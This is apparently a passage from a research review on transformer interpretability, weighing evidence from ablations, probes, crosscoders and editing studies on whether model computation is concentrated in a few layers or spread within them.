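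More recent work covers a wider range of sizes. *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (Bogdan, 2025) compares a 28-layer Llama model that has 3 billion parameters with an 80-layer one that has 70 billion. Bogdan gave the models short phrases such as "A church and organ" and trained classifiers to predict properties of the phrase from each layer's activity.

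In the small model, the features of a single object were easiest to read in layers 2 to 7, relations between two objects in layers 8 to 12, and analogies between two pairs of objects in layers 10 to 15. In the large model, relations and analogies were easiest to read in two separate ranges, layers 12 to 16 and layers 25 to 33, with a clear dip in between. Neighbouring layers in the large model also seemed to alternate in what they represented.

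The large model's second peak is at 31 to 41% of its depth, and the small model's peak for relations is at 29 to 43%. This fits well with Csordás and colleagues' suggestion that deeper models are stretched versions of shallower ones. The large model's earlier peak, at only 15 to 20%, does not fit. Larger models may therefore have an additional stage, or they may work out the same relation twice.

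If they do work it out twice, removing layers one at a time could miss both places, because each might make up for the loss of the other. But classifiers show only what information is present in a layer, not whether the model uses it. The large model also had further training to follow instructions, so the two models differ in more than size.

### Gene activity

Geneformer, the model of gene activity in single cells, is a doubtful example of computation spread out both across layers and within them, though it was given as one earlier. The score in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* measures how well the attention between two genes predicts whether switching off one changes the activity of the other, not how well Geneformer does what it was trained to do. The intact model scored 0.704, where 0.5 is chance and 1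 is perfect.

The score was still exactly 0.704 after the author removed all 18 heads in layer 14, the MLP in layer 15, or the MLPs in layers 13 to 15. The author takes this as a sign of redundancy, but the ablation tests may have used the attention in layer 13, which also scores 0.704 in the intact model. If so, none of these removals could have changed the score, because they all affect the model only after that point. Removing the MLP in layer 8, which comes earlier, lowered the score by 0.005.

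This could also explain why the top-ranked heads seemed to matter less than random ones. Heads that recover known gene regulation rank higher, and late layers do this best, so many of the top heads may come after layer 13. Removing the top heads still changed the model's output 23 times as much as removing random heads did. The Geneformer results are therefore weak evidence about how computation is distributed across its layers.

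In a second study, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) used features found by sparse autoencoders. Kendiukhov removed each of 4,065 features in layer 5 separately and counted how many features in three later layers changed noticeably. Each removal changed 343 later features on average, for a total of 1.39 million effects. Kendiukhov emphasises 72 "hub" features with more than 1,000 effects each, but none had more than 2,138, so together they account for at most 11% of the total. Influence on later layers was uneven but spread over a very large number of features.

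Kendiukhov also removed features in combination. Removing two had 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and removing three had 0.59 times the sum. Kendiukhov calls this redundancy, meaning that the features' effects overlap. If the features were backups for each other, the ratio would be above 1.

Kendiukhov's measure of effects could produce these ratios even without any overlap. The feature-tracing experiment used Cohen's $d$. Suppose two features have equal effects that add up, and the variation in one is uncorrelated with the variation in the other. If $d$ is the average change across cells divided by the standard deviation of that change, removing both features doubles the average but multiplies the standard deviation by only $\sqrt{2}$. $d$ then grows by a factor of 1.41 instead of 2, which gives a ratio of 0.71. For three features, the ratio would be 0.58.

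These values are close to those Kendiukhov reports. Features from different biological processes seemed to overlap just as much as features from the same process, which is also suspicious. The only set of three that mixed processes had a ratio of 0.56. If the combination experiment used the same measure, the ratios may be little evidence about redundancy. Measuring the change in a feature's activity directly would settle this.

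### 3D vision and the choice of test

The most thorough experiments on removing layers come from computer vision. In *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?*, Zhang, Caesar and colleagues (2026) studied three transformers that work out a scene's shape and the camera positions from several pictures. The part that combines the pictures has 48 layers in two of the models and 36 in the third. The researchers deleted every possible block of adjacent layers from this part, one block at a time, and tested the resulting 3,018 models on indoor and outdoor scenes.

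Removing a long run of early layers, or a shorter run near the end, reduced accuracy only slightly in all three models. Removing layers in between reduced it much more. The pattern was similar across all four datasets, and for both camera positions and shape.

Removing whole blocks of layers also reveals redundancy between neighbouring layers that removing one layer at a time can miss. These models could do without whole blocks of early layers, so the layers in a block cannot just be backups for each other.

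The researchers also removed a block of early layers and measured again how much damage removing each other block did. The results hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.97 between the two sets of measurements. Removing two blocks together did roughly as much damage as the sum of removing each one alone, a superadditivity ratio of about 1. The rest of the network doesn't seem to become more important when the early block is missing, as it would if it were a backup for that block.

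This is good evidence that some layers matter much more than others, but not that only a few matter. The most heavily reduced models lost up to 44% of their layers and stayed about as accurate as the originals, helped by a simple correction fitted to 100 scenes. In a 48-layer model, that would still leave about 27 layers. The early layers are also not comparable to those of a language model, because a separate image encoder processes the pictures first. Zhang and colleagues left the encoder intact and did not test individual heads or neurons.

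The removable layers are in a different place from where researchers usually find them in language models, whose middle and later layers tend to be easier to remove. However, Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by Kim and colleagues (2026) that the layers that appear redundant in language models can change substantially with the calibration objective, the measure researchers use to decide which layers to remove. This is consistent with the finding that the same models have critical layers for mathematics but not for factual recall. Which layers of a model are important may therefore depend on the objective.

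The 3D models seem less sensitive to this choice, but their objectives are closely related. A model that estimates the camera positions incorrectly will probably get the shape of the scene wrong too. Language tasks such as arithmetic and recalling facts have less in common.

### The evidence compared

Outside very small models, hardly any experiment has measured both whether computation is concentrated in a few layers and whether it is spread out within those same layers, for the same task. Experiments on vision-language models come closest, and they found the heads involved spread across many layers, with only a few in each.

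| Setting | Concentration across layers | Distribution within layers | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, mathematics | A few critical layers | Not measured | Good, but only two independent models |
| The same models, factual recall | No critical layer stands out | Not measured | Moderate, since single removals can miss redundant layers |
| GPT-2 small, induction | Heads in at least 8 of 12 layers | A few heads per layer | Good for this task |
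| Vision-language models, colour questions | Heads in 5 to 13 layers | At most a quarter of the heads in any layer | Moderate, since the method selects only outlying heads |
| Pythia, three tasks | On easy facts, ablating any one layer lowers accuracy by no more than 30% in the two larger models; not measured for the other tasks | Between 2 and 135 heads across the whole model; not measured within layers | Moderate |
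| Qwen2.5, names and facts | First layer in the two larger models | One key-value head, which serves six or seven query heads | Weak, since the damage may be general |
| Command A+ | Not measured | One of six expert families is a clear module | Weak, since the families may mix unrelated experts |
| Ten language models, ordinary text | Mostly earlier layers for the top prediction (Qwen3-14B) | Not measured within layers; 0.1% of connections recover the top prediction | Moderate for sparsity, weak for location |
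| Llama 3B and 70B, relations between objects | One peak in the small model and two in the large one | Not measured | Weak, since there were no ablations |
| Geneformer | Unclear | Influence spread over thousands of features in layer 5 | Weak |
| 3D vision models | Middle layers matter most, but more than half of all layers remain | Not measured | Good for layers |

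## What the pattern would mean for interpretability effort

If most of the computation behind a behaviour happens in a few layers, researchers can find those layers first and skip the heads and neurons in the others. If that computation is spread across many units within those layers, removing one unit at a time would reveal little, so the next step is to test sets of units. Searching over sets normally takes a great deal of compute, so the pattern would help most here, by limiting the search to a few layers.

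### What the search would cost

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads. Testing every layer and then every head in three chosen layers takes 32 + 96 = 128 tests, while testing every head in the model takes 1,024. The reduction is much larger when testing combinations of heads.

| Heads removed together | Whole model | Three chosen layers, same layer only | Three chosen layers, any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
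| 1 | 1,024 | 96 | 96 |
| 2 | 523,776 | 1,488 | 4,560 |
| 3 | 178,433,024 | 14,880 | 142,880 |

For single heads, there are other ways to save. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) switched off random groups of heads in Llama-3.1-8B and fitted

$$y = \beta_0 + \Phi x + \epsilon.$$

Here $y$ lists the model's scores in each test, $\beta_0$ is the score of the intact model, $\Phi$ records which heads were removed in each test, $x$ is the effect of removing each head, and $\epsilon$ is the difference between the actual scores and the sum. A penalty pushes most of the effects in $x$ to zero, on the assumption that only a few heads matter.

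After 100 tests, this method picked five heads whose removal cut accuracy on GSM8K by 48 points (41 on average over three runs). Removing the top five heads from 1,024 single-head tests also cut accuracy by 48 points, and removing five found by a slower search with 5,120 tests cut it by 55. Testing groups took slightly fewer tests than the 128 above and did not require choosing layers first.

But the method assumes that the heads' effects add up, so it could miss heads that back each other up. ProxySPEX, a similar method, also estimates interactions between heads. According to Bair and colleagues, its developers used 5,000 tests for each set of three layers, so knowing which three layers to search is far more useful with ProxySPEX than with the first method.

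*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* uses an intermediate approach on a model with 24 layers and 384 heads. It first tests whole layers to determine whether to include the middle ones. Two rounds of scoring then reduce the number of heads to 192 and then 48, which cuts the number of possible pairs from 73,536 to 1,128. The second round scores heads individually, so it could discard some that matter only in combination.

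### Trying the strategy on two models

We can check roughly how the strategy would have done on mathematics, because different groups have tested layers and heads in the same models.

Testing layers first, then the heads in the most important layer, would probably have worked in Qwen-2.5-7B. Nepal and colleagues found that removing layer 23 did the most damage. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, found that one head in layer 23 dominates the attention heads that matter for arithmetic prompts. If the layer numbers match across the two papers, testing the 28 layers and then the 28 heads in layer 23 would have found that head in 56 tests instead of 784.

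In Llama-3.1-8B, the strategy would have missed at least one important head. Nepal and colleagues' critical layers were 15 and 18, but the two heads that matter most in Bair and colleagues' results are in layers 15 and 16. Removing just those two lowers the GSM8K score by 35 points. Earlier research found that the head in layer 15 tends to attend to the second number in a sum and the one in layer 16 to the first.

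These results are also evidence against the claim that computation is spread out within these layers, at least for attention, since one head stands out in each of them. Computation could still be spread across the neurons in the same layers.

A layer search also has to distinguish damage to one task from general damage. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing one head in the second layer lowered accuracy by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on code and 38 on general language tests. A ranking by damage to mathematics alone would put that layer near the top. Testing each layer on a second, unrelated task would help distinguish the two and add only 32 tests.

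*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) shows how easily this goes wrong. It ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by how much removing each one hurt a copying task. Four of the top five were in the first two layers and the other was in the last. None was among the induction heads in layers 5 to 7 that account for most copying, according to *The Communication Map of a Transformer*. Removing one of the top five hurt copying by 0.41 nats on average, compared with 0.03 for a random head. But it hurt copying only 0.14 nats more than it hurt arithmetic, a difference within the range for random heads.

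Controls matched by layer also need several random draws. In *Inherited Heads* (2026), five random layer-matched sets of 29 heads in the same audio model gave accuracies from 1% to 65%.

### How the strategy can fail

The search misses layers that can replace each other, which is a realistic worry given self-repair. Testing every pair of layers as well would add 496 tests, for a total of 624, which is still fewer than testing every head would take.

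The strategy also fails if a circuit has parts in many layers. For example, the 21 heads behind Qwen-VL 7B's colour answers occupy nine layers, with no more than three in each, so a search of three layers would find at most nine of the heads. Testing pairs only within a layer is a problem even for a two-layer circuit, because researchers would never remove a previous-token head together with the induction head that depends on it.

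A third problem arises when removing heads from a layer does damage only if several are removed together. Suppose any one of four heads in a 32-head layer can do the job. The layer test would identify the layer, but removing one, two or three heads would do no damage, and there are 35,960 possible sets of four. Removing a random half of the heads works better, because about one in 20 such selections includes all four. In 100 such tests, about five would show damage, and few heads besides those four would have been removed in all five.

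*State Transfer Reveals Reuse in Controlled Routing* (2026) may describe a real example. Writing a control signal into a model worked best at layer 0 and not at all by layer 23. Removing the 12 most important heads lowered accuracy by only 4 points, though removing any of 60 layer-matched random sets lowered it less. Performance collapsed only after many more heads were removed. These results are close to the full pattern, but the heads may come from several layers.

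Heads in one layer can also cancel each other out, so that removing the layer changes nothing. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) found that some heads are harmful. They tested heads one at a time, kept the ten whose removal helped most, and then tried removing every set of two or three from those ten. Removing the best set for arithmetic in SmolLM3, a small open model, raised accuracy from 70.4% to 83.5%. They checked the result on separate questions, so the gain was not just luck in the search. They note that their search may miss the best set, because it drops heads whose removal helps only in combination with others.

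### Choosing a layer for probes and autoencoders

Many interpretability tools work on one layer at a time. These include sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity down into features, and probes, which are simple classifiers like the ones Bogdan used. If most of the computation happened in a few layers, researchers could train autoencoders for only three layers of a 32-layer model.

Researchers often choose the layer where a probe works best, but that may not be the layer where the model computes the information. If layer 10 writes a feature into the residual stream, the feature may still be there at layer 20, and a probe might work better there if the layers in between have strengthened it.

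Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, argues against relying on one best layer. Henry compared texts that express a concept, such as certainty, with texts that don't, using seven concepts and 35 models. For each layer $l$, the separation between the two groups is

$$S(l) = \frac{\lVert \bar{h}_A - \bar{h}_B \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_A + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_B\right)}},$$

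where $\bar{h}_A$ and $\bar{h}_B$ are the average activities of the two groups. The denominator measures how much activity varies within each group. Henry calls the region around each peak of this curve a concept allocation zone and finds an average of 2.2 zones per concept in each model. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the order of events in time has one peak at 17% of the depth and another at 50%.

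The peaks often seem to involve different features. The direction that separates the groups at a shallow peak had an average cosine similarity of 0.12 to 0.41 with the direction at a deep peak, depending on the concept. A probe trained at one peak could therefore miss much of what the model represents at the other. Bogdan's two peaks for relations between objects in a 70-billion-parameter model suggest something similar.

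The number of zones depends on the threshold for counting a peak. In GPT-2 XL, Henry found seven zones for seven concepts with a strict threshold and ten with a looser one. The zones also cover every layer by definition, so they cannot show that only some layers matter.

Henry is unusually open about other weaknesses. The second version of the paper withdraws several claims from the first, and the data confirmed none of the seven predictions Henry made in advance. One prediction was that the middle of a zone would be the best place to intervene. In Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT, removing a concept's direction worked about equally well at any layer after the concept had formed. The choice of layer mattered more in Qwen and Gemma.

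Henry also reports that probes just past the end of a zone did better than probes at its peak in 69% of cases. The figure fell to 53% in a comparison that controlled for depth, so most of this advantage seems to come from probing deeper in general. The paper gives good reasons to try several layers, but it doesn't provide a reliable rule for choosing one.

### Following features across layers

Researchers who train a separate autoencoder for every layer can count the same feature many times. If a feature from layer 5 stays in the residual stream until layer 24, they could conclude from the active features in each layer that 20 layers are involved, though only layer 5 computed it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a case from research on circuit tracing in which a chain of seven steps shrank to a single feature once features could span layers.

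Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, learn one list of features for several layers at once. In the notation of *fmxcoders* (2026), a crosscoder computes

$$z = \mathcal{S}\Big(\sum_{\ell} E_\ell^\top x_\ell + b\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_\ell = D_\ell z + b_\ell.$$

The matrices $E_\ell$ read each layer's activity $x_\ell$, $\mathcal{S}$ keeps only a few features active, and the matrices $D_\ell$ rebuild that activity from the shared feature list $z$. A feature that persists through 20 layers appears in $z$ only once.

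A feature can span several layers without those layers computing it together. Lindsey and colleagues found features whose direction changed gradually over most of the network. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* explains, such a feature could form gradually over many layers, or one layer could create it and later layers amplify it. Crosscoders can also use activations from later layers to determine whether a feature is active in an earlier one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes crosscoders that do this from causal crosscoders, which read only from the current layer and earlier ones. Causal crosscoders are better suited to finding where a feature originates.

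A cross-layer transcoder imitates what the MLPs do. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and adds to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones. To trace a computation on one prompt, researchers calculate how strongly each feature influences each later feature. *CLT-Forge* (2026) gives the formula

$$a = f\,J\,g,$$

where $f$ is what the first feature writes, $g$ is what the second reads, and $J$ describes how the model carries a small change from one to the other.

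Learning this extra information takes more weights. With 32 layers, single-layer transcoders need 32 sets of output weights, one for each layer, while a cross-layer transcoder needs 528, one for each pairing of a layer that features read from with a layer they can write to. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) compared the two in an image model and found them about equally accurate, but only the cross-layer version showed how much each layer contributed to later ones. Both worked well as replacements for the last few MLPs but worse when they replaced the MLPs in all layers, so they give only an approximate picture of how computation is distributed across a whole network.

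If computation is concentrated in a few layers, single-layer tools at those layers would be enough for many purposes. But researchers need a method that covers all layers to find out whether it is concentrated, and single-layer autoencoders are likely to make computation look more spread out than it is.

### Does knowing the location help with editing?

One practical reason to locate knowledge is to change it. ROME, an early editing method, used causal tracing to choose an MLP and then rewrote a fact there. In causal tracing, researchers corrupt a subject such as "Eiffel Tower" and use activation patching to find the layer that restores the answer "Paris".

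Hase and colleagues tested this approach in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) and found that the best layers for editing had little to do with the ones that causal tracing identified. They argue that a successful edit doesn't show that the chosen layer was necessary or the best option. An edit can outweigh the original computation without correcting it. If layer 16 adds 4 logits to "Paris", an edit that makes layer 20 add 6 logits to "Rome" will change the answer without changing layer 16.

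Later work mostly supports this. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites further tests in which causal tracing predicted editing success poorly, and uses gradients to choose layers instead. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) found that the traced location also depends on wording. It traced "Paris" to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on which of three sentences about the Eiffel Tower it used.

In some models, the layers that matter most for recalling facts are also the best ones to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that generate text by filling in masked words. In LLaDA, the rank correlation between a layer's importance for recall and how well editing it worked was 0.98. In Dream, it was only 0.33, because editing worked well over a much wider range of layers than recall seemed to use.

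The choice of which layers to edit may not matter much. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing the last three layers of Gemma 3, editing layers found by causal tracing, and choosing layers separately for each edit. All three succeeded on 95 to 96% of edits. On the measure where they differed most, they scored 70.9, 75.0 and 76.3 respectively.

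The best case for locating knowledge before editing it comes from questions that combine several facts. When a model's knowledge of who leads a country is edited, it may name the new leader but still give the old leader's party. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the connections GPT-2 Large uses to answer such questions, then trained only the parts of the model along those connections.

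| Parts updated | Accuracy on the edited fact | Accuracy on questions that combine facts |
|---|---|---|
| Parts in the circuit | 73% | 68% |
| Whole model | 61% | 39% |
| All MLPs | 59% | 26% |
| Parts on random connections | 26% | 15% |

The location evidently helped, but not because it was limited to a few layers, since the important ranges cover 24 of the model's 36 layers. The MLPs mattered most in layers 0 to 10 and 17 to 22, and both heads and MLPs mattered in layers 29 to 35. In the one example that Zhao and colleagues show in detail, only a few heads took part even in the most important layers, which fits the circuit view better than the claim that computation is spread out within layers.

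This result calls for caution because the researchers found each circuit using a question that combined the facts, so the method used information about the test that the other three versions did not. The advantage over the best rival method also shrank from 15 points in GPT-2 Large to 3 points in GPT-J, a larger model.

### An audit of claims about localised abilities

Editing tests whether a location is useful, but not whether researchers understand what happens there. Quirke's paper audits claims about what a location does. Researchers often assign a role to a head because it passes three tests: removing it damages a behaviour, a probe can read the relevant information from it, and restoring its activity repairs the damage. Quirke added a fourth test. If a head carries the instruction to add, copying its activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add.

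Quirke tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on prompts about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times, with factual questions as a control. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and topic, removing some set of up to five heads clearly damaged performance on that topic more than on others. The heads' activity also predicted the topic with 76 to 93% accuracy.

But none of the heads passed the fourth test. The most instructive example is a head that Qwen2.5-7B uses for time calculations. Restoring its activity on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. Copying its activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt made the addition answer more likely by 1.21 nats, but copying it from another subtraction prompt raised that same answer by 1.34 nats. The head seems to carry general information about the prompt, not the choice of operation.

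The arithmetic label for the head in layer 23 is also doubtful, because the head mattered almost entirely while the model was producing the answer, and removing it also damaged answers that had nothing to do with arithmetic. The two-stage search would have found this head in 56 tests, but a researcher who then concluded that Qwen does arithmetic there would probably have been wrong.

Quirke's audit ran the full fourth test on only about eight of 15 combinations, with 25 questions per topic. The test might also have missed a head that did carry an operation. The method could transfer a known instruction into a prompt that left the task open, but the same instruction had no effect on a prompt that explicitly asked for something else. In a toy model, the method overrode the prompt's instruction in one of three training runs, and the other two were inconclusive. The operation may also be in MLPs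 or in groups of heads that Quirke did not test. The results therefore show that the usual three tests are not enough to establish a location for these abilities, but they don't show that no location exists.

### Where each view would put the next effort

Researchers who see layers as the functional units would test more layers before looking at any heads. They need to find critical layers for mathematics in more than two independent models, and the same pattern for other abilities. Within the layers known to be critical, they would remove heads and neurons in groups, since nobody has yet measured how computation is distributed among them.

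Researchers who expect a few heads and neurons to perform the computation already have good candidates, such as the two heads in Llama-3.1-8B that attend to the numbers in a sum. They would learn more by running the fourth test on these two heads than by finding more. They would also have to show that they find the same heads with a different search method, because one task can have many sufficient circuits.

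Researchers who think computation is spread across layers have reason to doubt single-layer tests, because the remaining layers may compensate for the one removed. They would instead remove layers in pairs and blocks and measure the damage in logits. Testing all 496 pairs in a 32-layer model is practical and would help settle the disagreement with the first view. If the same few layers still stand out, compensation is a poor explanation for why the others seemed unimportant.

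Researchers who think modules span heads and layers would delay this counting until they have better units. They would work on cross-layer transcoders and weight decomposition, and especially on making both more exact, since neither yet reproduces a whole model faithfully. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model, so an obvious next step would be to apply their method to a model with critical layers for mathematics. This could show whether the computation in those layers comes from many separate mechanisms or from one that involves many heads and neurons.
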